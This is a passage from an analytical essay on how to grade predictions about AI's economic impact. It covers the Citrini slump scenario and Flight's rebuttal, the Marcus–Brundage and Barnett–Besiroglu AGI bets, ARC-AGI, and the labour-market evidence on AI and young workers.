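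It also leaves open what to measure. TechInformed describes a Federal Reserve staff note that compared three surveys from around the end of 2025. About 18% of firms had adopted AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and an estimated 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted it. Adoption could speed up by one of these measures and stay flat by another.

The second condition is the least necessary of the five. Flight argued that many physical, supervisory and personal tasks are expensive to automate, and that AI may help office workers as Microsoft Office did. Those are reasons to doubt that AI will replace nearly all labour, but they don't show that a slump requires it to. About 90% of the labour force still has work in Citrini's scenario, and American unemployment reached 10% in October 2009 after a financial crisis that had little to do with automation. Flight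 could answer that the economy recovered from that slump and that he was writing about a sustained one, but he didn't say how long a slump must last to count as sustained.

On fiscal policy, he expected democratic governments to step in before the worst happened. Axios likewise questioned whether Washington would fail to act aggressively. Yet a government can respond too little or too late. In the scenario, the government keeps paying unemployment benefits while politicians argue about larger transfers, and its tax receipts run 12% below official projections. The government does respond, though weakly, so Citrini's crisis happens without meeting Flight's third condition.

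His fourth condition is too strict in the same way. Flight was right that owners of capital spend some of each extra dollar, but they tend to spend less of it than workers do. Suppose AI moves $10 from wages to profits, and that workers would have spent $9 of it while owners spend $4. Consumption falls by $5. If investment rises by $3, which is far from negligible, demand still falls by $2. Citrini's example is a company that cuts its payroll from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI budget from $5 million to $20 million. AI spending quadruples, but the company's total spending drops by $15 million. Citrini needed to show, but didn't, that the people who end up with the $15 million would leave much of it unspent.

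Flight argued that rapid automation would raise demand for computing power, and therefore its price, until people were cheaper than machines for some tasks. This could slow automation, but computing only has to be cheaper than a worker to replace one. Citrini imagined an AI agent that does the job of a $180,000-a-year product manager for $200 a month. The manager costs $15,000 a month, so the agent would still be cheaper if its price rose seventyfold. Citrini invented the $200 figure, but the same comparison works with real prices.

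The last two conditions are also hard to meet together. To expand computing power without limit, companies would have to invest in a great many data centres and chip factories. Flight himself put AI capital spending at $650 billion, or 2% of US GDP. Unless most of the added computing power came from more efficient software, a world that met his fifth condition would be unlikely to meet his fourth. The full list would therefore remain hard to meet even if a slump were on its way.

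The list leaves out a slump that begins because AI disappoints. In *AI briefing*, the economist Josh Bivens described AI spending as strong but fragile at a time when other parts of GDP were weak, and he considered the spending that depends on high share prices even more fragile. According to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, thinks that AI companies depend increasingly on outside money while their revenue lags behind expectations, and that a change of mood could cut off the funding. Such a slump would not require faster adoption or mass layoffs.

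### Which claim the list protects

Flight stated his requirement three times in the same note. In the first version, labour income falls without a compensating rise in investment, fiscal transfers or demand from abroad. In the second, AI automates nearly all economically relevant labour and governments do extremely little to redistribute the gains. The third version, at the end of the note, is the list of five conditions.

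The three versions differ greatly in strength. Suppose AI eliminates 15% of jobs, Congress passes a small relief package, investment rises a little, and demand stays low for three years. The first version allows for this, since nothing made up for the lost wages, but the other two rule it out. Someone who cites the five conditions now to show that a slump is nearly impossible could cite the first version after a slump to show that Flight had allowed for it. Nothing suggests that Flight intends this motte-and-bailey argument, but readers need to know which version he would stand by. *More on the economics of AGI*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces only the strictest version, the five conditions.

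Flight also conceded that labour's share of national income could collapse if companies could replace nearly all human labour with AI at a stable cost. He thought demand might hold up even then, because owners could spend or reinvest their profits and governments could tax them. His five conditions therefore help defend the claim that AI will not cause a lasting slump, but not the claim that it will not cause mass job loss, which is probably what most readers of Citrini's memo were worried about.

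Flight made separate arguments about jobs, mostly from history. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted that rising productivity would shorten the working week to fifteen hours by the early twenty-first century. Productivity rose, but people mostly chose to consume more instead of working less. Flight expected human wants to keep expanding in the same way. This supports his argument only if companies still need people to satisfy the new wants, and Citrini replied that AI also improves at the work displaced people would move into.

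Lichtenberg reports that in the same week, the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky wrote to Robert Armstrong of the *Financial Times* about a less comforting precedent called "Engels' pause". In the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, British output per person grew but wages stagnated. Robert Allen, the economist who named the pause, told Armstrong that he thinks a similar one began in the United States and Britain in the early 1970s. Engels' pause supports Citrini's fear that workers could miss out on the gains from a new technology. But output grew throughout, so it also supports Flight's view that this could happen without a slump.

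### Two indicators that could have failed alone

Flight's note contains better tests than his list. He proposed that if AI were about to displace workers, daily use of AI at work would turn sharply upwards in the Real-Time Population Survey, which questions American adults of working age. He found daily use "unexpectedly stable". This single observation could have gone against him, and anyone can check again when new results come out. But he didn't specify how sharp the upturn would have to be.

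The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* reports that 10.9% of surveyed workers used AI daily at work in August 2024. A tracker by Dror Poleg shows weekly use rising from roughly three in ten workers in late 2024 to nearly four in ten in the second quarter of 2026, with slow rises in the share of working hours that AI assists and saves. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* also reports that people are using the tools more often. Daily use was at a record 13% in a separate Gallup poll from February 2026, covered in Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026).

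AI use is also still shallow. In September, the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reported that at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations, but at least half do in only 40% of them. AI use at work is no longer quite "stable", but these figures look more like gradual growth than the sudden turn Flight had in mind. The indicator can miss job losses, though, because it counts only people who have jobs. A worker who loses a job to AI drops out of it, and a colleague who already used AI every day counts the same before and after the layoff.

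His other indicator was the number of job postings for software engineers on Indeed, which had risen 11% in a year, though from a low level. FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, an index that sets February 2020 at 100, stood at 71 in late February 2026. In June, Indeed Hiring Lab reported that software postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, which puts the index at about 72.5, a gain of only about 2% in four months. In mid-August, Poleg still found in *Software development job postings vs. all jobs* that demand for software developers was much weaker than demand for workers in general.

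Citrini had used the same data in its scenario, where Indeed reports a sharp fall in postings for software, finance and consulting jobs in November and December 2026. Lichtenberg presented the 11% rise as contradicting Citrini's claim that such jobs were already collapsing, but Citrini had set the collapse in postings nine months later. The two sides had unintentionally found a shared test. A sharp fall at the end of 2026 would favour Citrini, and a continued recovery would favour Flight. Up to the summer, the figures favoured Flight.

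### What would have counted against Citrini

Citrini called the memo "a scenario, not a prediction" at the start and said at the end that some of the events would certainly not happen. Taken literally, these caveats mean that no single missed event could show Citrini to be wrong. The scenario still contains many dates and numbers, far more than Flight's reply.

| Date in the scenario | Event |
|---|---|
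| October 2026 | The S&P 500 is close to 8,000, and US job openings fall below 5.5 million |
| November and December 2026 | Indeed postings fall sharply in software, finance and consulting |
| Second quarter of 2027 | Real GDP has fallen for two quarters in a row |
| Third quarter of 2027 | New claims for unemployment benefits jump to 487,000 |
| June 2028 | Unemployment is 10.2%, and labour's share of GDP is 46%, down from 56% in 2024 |

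Some of these would be poor tests even if Citrini had offered them as predictions. People who expect AI to make everyone richer also expect share prices to rise, so an S&P 500 near 8,000 would not distinguish the two views. Job openings and GDP also fall in ordinary recessions. The drop in labour's share of income is more useful, because Citrini's account depends on income moving from workers to the owners of AI on a scale that ordinary recessions don't produce.

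The spiral matters more than the dates. It is an argument by steps in which better AI leads to layoffs, layoffs lead to lower spending, and lower spending leads companies to buy more AI. If AI kept improving through 2027 while white-collar employment held steady, the first step would have failed, at least at the speed Citrini imagined. If companies laid off large numbers of well-paid workers and total consumer spending held up, the second would have failed. If companies reacted to weak sales by cutting their AI budgets, as Carson Group expects, the spiral would have the brake that Citrini said it lacked. Any of these could happen before 2028, so Citrini could have named them as an any-of condition and kept the disclaimer about dates.

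Citrini did commit itself to two predictions. It was certain that machine intelligence would continue to accelerate, and it said that the premium on human intelligence would narrow. The first could come true without any crisis. Michael Bloch's companion scenario, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom*, has the same premise, the opposite ending and an almost identical disclaimer. Both scenarios assume faster progress in AI, so that progress can't count as evidence for one over the other. *Citrini's scenario is a great but deeply flawed thought*, a long reply on LessWrong, questions the premise itself, arguing that AI as capable as the memo describes would probably kill everyone, a far greater concern than the mortgage market.

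Most economists who replied to Citrini thought the crisis unlikely, but few claimed to have ruled it out. Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, wrote on X that thinking through such risks was useful. Axios reports that he still assumed by default that a new shock would not be radically different from earlier ones. The Kent Clark Center asked a panel of finance experts whether an AI-driven productivity boom in services over the next five years would substantially reduce the stock market value of firms with many white-collar employees. Weighted by confidence, 61% were uncertain, 29% disagreed and 10% agreed. But the question was about share prices, which can rise because a firm has laid off half its staff.

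## Bets on lists of tasks AI was expected to fail

People who make a bet have to agree in advance who pays, how much, and on what evidence. Since 2022, several people who doubted that AGI was close have offered bets on lists of tasks, and AI has now improved enough to make the wording of those bets harder to apply.

### Marcus's offer to Musk

In 2022 Elon Musk said that he expected AGI by 2029. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the methods behind today's AI, offered to bet against it. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to:

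1. watch a film and tell you accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motivations;
2. read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text;
3. work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen;
4. reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, without gluing together existing libraries;
5. turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

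Musk would win if AI could do at least three of the five tasks. Marcus reasoned that one or two successes would not show that AI had become general. He first offered $100,000. Others soon matched him, and Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) publicly offered Musk the larger bet in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. Musk didn't take the bet, so the two sides never agreed on a judge.

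Marcus could lose the bet even if AI never cooked a meal, because success with films, novels and proofs would be enough. The Metaculus forecasting page *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* showed a 96% chance that AI would do at least three of the five tasks before 2030, with 99% for the novel and 90% for the proofs. Cooking is probably the furthest off. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, September 2026) quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thinks no humanoid robot in use is anywhere near 1% as productive as a person.

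In June 2024 Marcus added, and dated, a requirement that a single system do the three tasks. This made the bet harder for him to lose. But he had from the start justified the threshold by the need for generality, and nobody had accepted the bet, so he wasn't changing the terms to avoid a counterexample.

Marcus set a stricter condition for a bolder claim. In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, Marcus accepted that AI might do some of the things on his lists by then, "but all of them?" Requiring all of them is fair here, since an AI smarter than any one human should be able to do whatever any person can. Failing one task would refute Musk's claim, though it would not show that AI was far from human ability.

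### Eight tasks out of ten

At the end of 2024, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a bet offered by Marcus. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks they agreed on, four of them from the letter to Musk. Brundage wins if AI can do eight by the end of 2027. The two men left out physical tasks such as cooking and agreed to give broad discretion to a panel of judges whom both must accept.

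| Task | What the judges may have to decide |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers | How many mistakes about the plot to allow |
| Reliably answer questions about a new novel | Whether to compare AI with an average reader or a careful one |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations | Which errors are obvious |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours | How many games to try |
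| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | How many briefs in a row must be clean |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | What counts as a bug |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction | Whose taste to trust |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | How to rate a script that nobody has filmed |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | How to recognise one within months |
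| Convert proofs from the literature into a form that a computer can check | Which papers to use |

Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if he loses, and Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if Brundage wins. At those odds, an ordinary gambler in Brundage's place would need to be at least 91% sure of winning (20/22). But each man has promised to donate his share whatever happens, so the bet only decides who picks the charity. They also warned readers not to take the odds as a sign that Marcus lacks confidence. In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning.

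The threshold is harder to meet than it looks. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that because AI can miss only two tasks, it must succeed at one or more of the books, the screenplays and the scientific discoveries. Brundage would lose the bet even if an AI did the other seven perfectly. Both men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, but failing only those three would hardly be evidence against it, since very few people could do any of them.

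### "Reliably", "bug-free" and "little or no human involvement"

Human experts would fail the coding task if the judges read "bug-free" literally, because almost all large programs contain bugs. Testing can't show that no bugs are left. A mathematical proof can show that a program meets a formal specification, but this task starts from a request in ordinary language, perhaps from someone who never thought about what the program should do in unusual cases. The bet describes two of its tasks as needing the abilities of human experts, which suggests that the judges could sensibly pass an AI if its code has no more bugs than a good programmer's.

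"Reliably" has the same problem. Suppose an AI answers 97 of 100 questions about a novel correctly. Whether that counts as reliable depends on how many a human reader would get right, which the terms don't specify.

The books, screenplays and discoveries must come with "little or no human involvement", but the terms allow about ten person-weeks of effort and $1 million of computing per task. Spending those weeks adapting a system to write novels seems to be within the rules, while spending them telling it what is wrong with each chapter probably isn't, but the terms don't specify where the limit is. The judges might also have to decide whether a major mathematical proof counts as a "scientific discovery" of Nobel calibre, since there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics.

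Marcus and Brundage made two of the tasks more precise after publishing the bet. They specified that the biographies and obituaries should match the length and quality of obituaries in the *New York Times*. For the proofs, they drew on a discussion between the mathematician Daniel Litt and Ernest Davis, who had framed the original task. AI now has to convert twenty papers from different areas of mathematics, all of which rely on results already in formal libraries, and get all twenty right. This replaced "arbitrary" with a number and made the task easier, which was against Marcus's interest. It doesn't settle whether AI would succeed if it produced a valid proof that differed from the one in the paper, a question a reader had asked under Marcus's letter to Musk.

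The judges don't need to rule for another year, and the two sides would probably disagree about the current score. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor judged that Marcus had correctly predicted AI would not be able to do any four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025, though it could perhaps do the reading task. In September 2026 Marcus put the number solved at "approximately zero".

That is hard to assess because he didn't grade the tasks one by one. The evidence is strongest for the proofs. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), in which a forecaster scores predictions made in January, reports that AI agents settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions and that formal proof checkers verified the results. A system that can do this can write a good deal of formal mathematics, but getting twenty papers out of twenty is a different test.

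Video games are harder to judge. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May, and the company's Fable model finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June after about 50 hours of play. But the bet requires new games, and these are old ones with many guides online. In the newer *Slay the Spire 2*, agents with software built for the game won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a higher one. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a benchmark, based on a complex board game, that suggests AI still struggles to learn from experience.

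AI seems further from writing the books. Planned Obsolescence remarks on how poor AI agents' writing still is, in a piece that otherwise reports faster progress than expected.

Marcus's low count is defensible if "reliably" means almost never failing, but much less defensible if AI only has to match a competent person. He hasn't redefined any task to exclude a success, but the original wording allows both readings, so he could exclude one without redefining anything.

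### Two milestones out of seven

In April 2022 the forecasters Barnett and Besiroglu proposed a bet with much more precise terms in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. An online post had put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%, which they thought far too high. They offered to bet that no more than one of seven milestones would occur, either by 1 January 2026 at even odds or by 1 January 2030 at 3 to 1 in their own favour.

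| Milestone | Matthew Barnett's later comment |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | Guessing already scores 25%, so 80% need not show high competence |
| A training run of over 10³⁰ operations, or on hardware worth $1 billion | The existing trend would get there |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are routine |
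| Over 80% of the competition problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt | Incorrect code could pass the tests |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | He had relied on an exaggerated idea of the difficulty |
| A robot that washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed | He still thought this one was right |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving software | Many human drivers go much further than that |

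Most milestones could be settled with a public document alone. Settling the robot milestone meant emailing the first author to ask whether the relevant paper or video met the terms. The Tesla milestone required the company to publish error rates that counted mistakes a human driver had prevented, so it could remain unmet just because Tesla kept the figures private.

Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against Barnett's $500 on the 2026 date, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against Barnett's $500 on the 2030 date. To come out ahead on average in the 2030 bet, Barnett needed more than a 25% chance of winning, while Helm-Burger needed more than 75%. Barnett admitted that he expected to lose it. A commenter complained that someone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance could reasonably refuse the bet. Barnett answered that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so a person with short timelines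 should find them much more likely than AGI itself. His answer was reasonable, but the refusals still couldn't show that people with short timelines were insincere.

Within months, Google's Minerva model did far better on MATH than Barnett had expected. He downloaded the problems, found many of them simple, and lowered his estimated chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. He said he had mainly learned that the dataset was easy, and that his median date for AGI had moved by only a few years. Faced with Duhem's choice of which assumption to blame, Barnett gave up the assumption that MATH was hard and kept most of his view of AI.

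He had some grounds for doing so, since he had looked at the problems and could say what was wrong with them. But a commenter replied that if a small, old model had held the previous record, existing models had been better at mathematics than anyone realised, and that this was a reason to expect faster progress. The commenter offered a second bet with a replacement for MATH. Barnett declined, saying he had been too careless the first time and didn't want to research another milestone. As a result, no second bet tested his explanation.

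His later conduct was better than most. He conceded in March 2023, almost three years before the first deadline, and Tamay Besiroglu did the same that December. Their terms excluded any benchmark result where test questions had leaked into the training data, so they could have disputed results for years, but they paid instead. By 2025, when AI won gold at the mathematical olympiad, enough milestones had been met for them to lose anyway, though the robot and Tesla milestones had not.

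After losing the bet, Barnett also moved his forecast for AI that would "radically transform the human condition" from about 2070 to 2047, and his forecast for AI that does very well in college exams from about 2030 to 2025. He had explained while the offer was still new that he saw a huge gap between passing benchmarks and reshaping the economy, so keeping the two forecasts separate was not a retreat to a harder definition of AGI.

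Planned Obsolescence describes a similar choice about how to read a prediction's wording. In January the forecaster had given AI a 20% chance of writing from scratch, by the end of 2026, a paper that a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. AI then produced the mathematics, but several people doubted that it could explain the work well enough to write the paper. The forecaster accepted that this left the prediction ambiguous but counted it as beaten "in spirit", because it was meant to test the mathematics.

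### ARC-AGI and the moving test

People who expect AGI soon often complain that sceptics change its definition whenever AI passes a test. They often cite the ARC-AGI benchmarks, the first of which François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Most people find this fairly easy. In late 2024 an OpenAI model reached a roughly human score using a great deal of computing power. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025, and the best models at first scored only a few percent, though later ones did far better. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small interactive games whose rules the player must discover.

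Chollet has a criterion for when this should stop. AGI will have arrived, he argues, when people can no longer come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. If E(t) means that task t is easy for people and H(t) that it is hard for AI, then AGI has arrived when

¬∃t (E(t) ∧ H(t)), which is the same as ∀t (E(t) → ¬H(t)).

One such task is enough to show that AGI has not arrived, but solving it doesn't prove the opposite, so Chollet can replace a solved benchmark without changing his definition. It also helps to keep the old results in view. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmarks, does this in *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, a page that reports the same model's results on all three versions.

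The drawback is that "AGI has not arrived" can now be refuted only by showing that AI can do every task on an endless list. Nobody can check every task, so in practice the claim fails only when people have searched hard for a task AI can't do and found none. Chollet's supporters could make the claim testable by saying how hard a search they would accept. For example, they might agree to concede if a well-funded team spent a year looking for a task that four in five adults can do and the best AI can't, and found none. They should also lower their confidence as such tasks become harder to find. A new benchmark by itself is a poor guide to how hard they are to find, because its designers choose tasks that current AI fails.

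Replacing a test is a retreat if the critic had said that passing it would be sufficient. A critic who said "I'll call it general when it solves these puzzles" should concede once it does, but one who said only that "an AI that can't solve these puzzles isn't general" can accept the solution and look for another weakness. Gradually stretching "easy for people" to include tasks only specialists can do is also a retreat. The Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks don't count by Chollet's standard, so AI could meet his criterion and Brundage could still lose his bet.

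### Is AGI a degenerating programme?

Definitions can also become easier to meet. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records that in August Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, repeated his claim that AGI had already been achieved, while arguing that the label matters less than what AI can do. AGI once meant human-level ability in every kind of task, and Turing's conversation test was the usual measure. Once chatbots could hold a conversation, people turned to benchmarks, then to economic value, and some now use the term for systems that already exist. A critic could argue, in Lakatos's terms, that the optimists' programme is degenerating because each change only accommodates the latest disappointment.

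The history doesn't fit this account very well. OpenAI defined AGI by economically valuable work in its 2018 charter, years before the chatbots and benchmarks that supposedly forced the change. The people involved also don't share one programme, so Huang's looser use of the word can't be a retreat by Chollet, who never accepted it. Taylor collected predictions in which AGI means proving theorems as well as one particular programmer does, replacing people in most jobs (weighted by power), or doing every job. Taylor concluded that the term is becoming less useful, which is a good reason to define it each time but doesn't show that anyone cheated.

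Some of the optimists' predictions have also been right. Barnett and Besiroglu lost money betting against people who expected faster progress. Planned Obsolescence estimates that AI reached the milestones in its January forecasts 30% to 50% faster than predicted. People can forecast accurately even when they use confused terms, as long as their forecasts are about something else that can be checked.

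The charge is more convincing against a forecast that depends on an undefined term. The State of AI Report (2026) grades its own predictions from the year before, and the latest edition recorded two hits, five partial hits and three misses. One of the misses predicted that a big retailer would make over 5% of its online sales through AI agents and that spending on advertising for such agents would reach $5 billion. The evidence established neither. One of the new predictions reads, in full, "AGI 2027." Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean commentary on the report, notes that this prediction has no definition. He contrasts it with a survey of experts and skilled forecasters that defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of a human. Their median date was 2050. Whoever grades "AGI 2027" next autumn will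 have to choose a definition after seeing what AI can do.

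## What counts as AI taking jobs

AI can take jobs in several ways. A company can dismiss people, stop hiring beginners or pay less for the same work, and different statistics measure each of these. Forecasts about jobs ought still to be easier to grade than "AGI 2027", because governments and payroll companies count workers every month. But someone who predicts one of these changes and then finds another has to decide whether the prediction came true.

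### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed it might take ten.

The ten years ended this autumn. In May 2025, Steve Lohr reported in the *New York Times* that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Deena Mousa wrote in the magazine *Works in Progress* that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in radiology in 2025. According to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, AI can already outperform doctors in radiology, yet radiologists are busier and better paid than ever.

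Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI to make radiologists more efficient and more accurate.

Hinton made a real concession when he admitted he was wrong about timing. His narrowing of the claim to reading images is harder to judge. His prediction was about how well AI would perform, so he may well have been thinking of images all along. But his advice to stop training radiologists made sense only if reading images was nearly the whole job. Radiologists also advise other doctors, decide which scans to do and carry out procedures, and doctors may order more scans when each one takes less time to read. Hinton's restatement therefore gives up the advice that made the remark famous. It also has no number or date, so it would be hard to show that it is wrong.

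### Amodei's warning

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. American unemployment was then 4.2%, so even 10% would mean roughly ten million more people out of work.

This forecast is more specific than most warnings about AI because it has figures and a deadline of May 2030. But Amodei said only that this "could" happen, so he would not be strictly wrong if it didn't. The forecast also has two parts, and one could come true without the other. Half the entry-level office jobs could disappear without 10% unemployment if young people found other work, and a financial crisis could cause 10% unemployment even if AI replaced no workers.

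Others have since changed the forecast by repeating it loosely. *What is really happening to jobs?*, an evidence review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), says Amodei predicted the loss of half of white-collar jobs and 20% unemployment. That leaves out "entry-level", the lower unemployment figure and the time window, which makes the forecast much easier to refute. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, saw no significant impact of AI on the American labour market. McCrory was writing in July 2026, with nearly four years of the window left, so his finding counts against the fast end of Amodei's range but can't show that the forecast was wrong.

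### Missing young workers

The best-known evidence on Amodei's side is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a paper by three Stanford economists first published in August 2025 and revised a year later. They used records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million American workers, and followed a fixed set of firms with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could help with or do, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

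Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two job groups most exposed to AI has fallen by about 11% since 2022, while in the other three it has grown by about 10%. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89/110 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues report no evidence of widespread job displacement.

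The gap opened because firms hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs. The rate at which young workers leave or lose those jobs has fallen since 2022, at least as much as in the least exposed occupations. The gap is largest in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to automate tasks. Workers over 40 have done slightly better in occupations where people mostly use it for assistance.

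Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause, and they give several reasons for doubt, including a pandemic boom in exposed occupations. Young workers' employment in those occupations gained about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations by mid-2020, then lost all of that gain by November 2022. If the decline were only a reversal of the boom, it should have stopped there, but it continued for about another 17 points. It also continued after interest rates had peaked, which makes higher rates a less likely explanation too.

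Education is a more serious problem, because comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the gap between the most and least exposed from 18 points to 9. This could mean that something else, such as disrupted schooling, is hurting young graduates. It could also mean that AI is best at what people learn in college, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate.

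ADP's clients may also be unusual. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller figure could easily be due to chance. The two sources' figures are very close for professional, information and financial firms and differ most for education, health and public administration, where changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the difference.

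The study's headline figure also changed. The first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* reported a 13% decline, and the version three months later reported 16% (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2025). These figures are not directly comparable with the latest one, 19%, because they came from a regression that removed shocks affecting a whole firm, while the 19% is a plain comparison. By that plain comparison, the shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

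Meanwhile the regression became less convincing. The economists improved the way they link ADP's occupation codes to the measures of exposure, and filled in missing codes where they could. When they ran the original regression on the current data, the decline for the most exposed group was about 5%, less than half the original estimate and no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the next most exposed group held up, at about 12%.

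Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replaced their headline measure after the old one had weakened, which is a reason for suspicion. But they disclosed the change, printed the weaker results in an appendix, and acknowledged in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that the firm-level estimates had become more sensitive to technical choices. They also update the main results every month on a public dashboard, where anyone can see if the gap closes. The evidence that young workers in exposed jobs have fallen behind is stronger than it was a year ago, but the evidence that this isn't due to which firms they work for is somewhat weaker.

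### The economy as a whole

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, looks for much larger changes. In 2025 its researchers measured how the share of workers in each occupation had shifted in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release, and compared this with similar periods after the arrival of computers and the internet. The shares had changed slightly faster this time, but the faster change began before ChatGPT. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI stayed steady, and the unemployed were no more likely than before to come from exposed jobs. An update on 14 October 2026 still found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

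SIEPR reaches a similar conclusion from unemployment rates. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. If AI were putting many people out of work, the first figure should be clearly higher than the second.

These findings are compatible with the Stanford ones. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and the decline in exposed jobs reduced their total employment by about 6%. That is less than 0.6% of employment at all ages, which would be hard to notice in the occupational mix. Unemployment statistics also classify people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job isn't counted under any occupation. The Yale researchers, writing for Brookings, conceded that their method might miss a small disruption but said that it would detect a large one.

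Two studies from September 2026 looked for evidence that AI was taking jobs from recent graduates. Larry Fink, the head of the investment firm BlackRock, had worried that 2026 graduates could face their highest unemployment rate in years, even without a recession. In one of the studies, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) checked the figures for June, July and August. Unemployment among recent graduates had not spiked compared with earlier summers, nor had it risen significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

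*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, reports worse outcomes. For new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop is much worse off but isn't unemployed, so the two studies may be describing the same thing.

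A more sceptical review from Brookings calls the evidence inconclusive and says that claims of harm to particular groups are premature. Researchers' measures of exposure to AI don't fully agree, and exposed occupations differ from others in how much firms over-hired during the pandemic and how easily people can do the work from home. The review adds that any lasting effect of AI would probably take years to show up in the data. That warning is fair, but if today's data are too early to reveal much about AI's effects, a lack of job losses today is also weak evidence that they won't come.

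### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Companies sometimes give AI as the reason for a layoff. Rogelberg (2026), in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*, gives figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts. In the first eleven months of 2025, American employers attributed 55,000 cuts (4.5% of the total) to AI and 245,000 to market and economic conditions. By June 2026, according to a headline that SIEPR cites, AI had become the top reason for job cuts.

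Many economists distrust these counts and accuse companies of "AI-washing", or blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, told Rogelberg that chief executives would rather talk about a changing world than admit to mismanagement. The consultancy Oxford Economics suspects that some firms are presenting layoffs caused by past over-hiring as good news. Companies have a clear motive to exaggerate AI's role, but that doesn't show that a particular claim is false. A sceptic who answers every announcement with "AI-washing" is relying on an auxiliary assumption that can explain away any number of layoffs.

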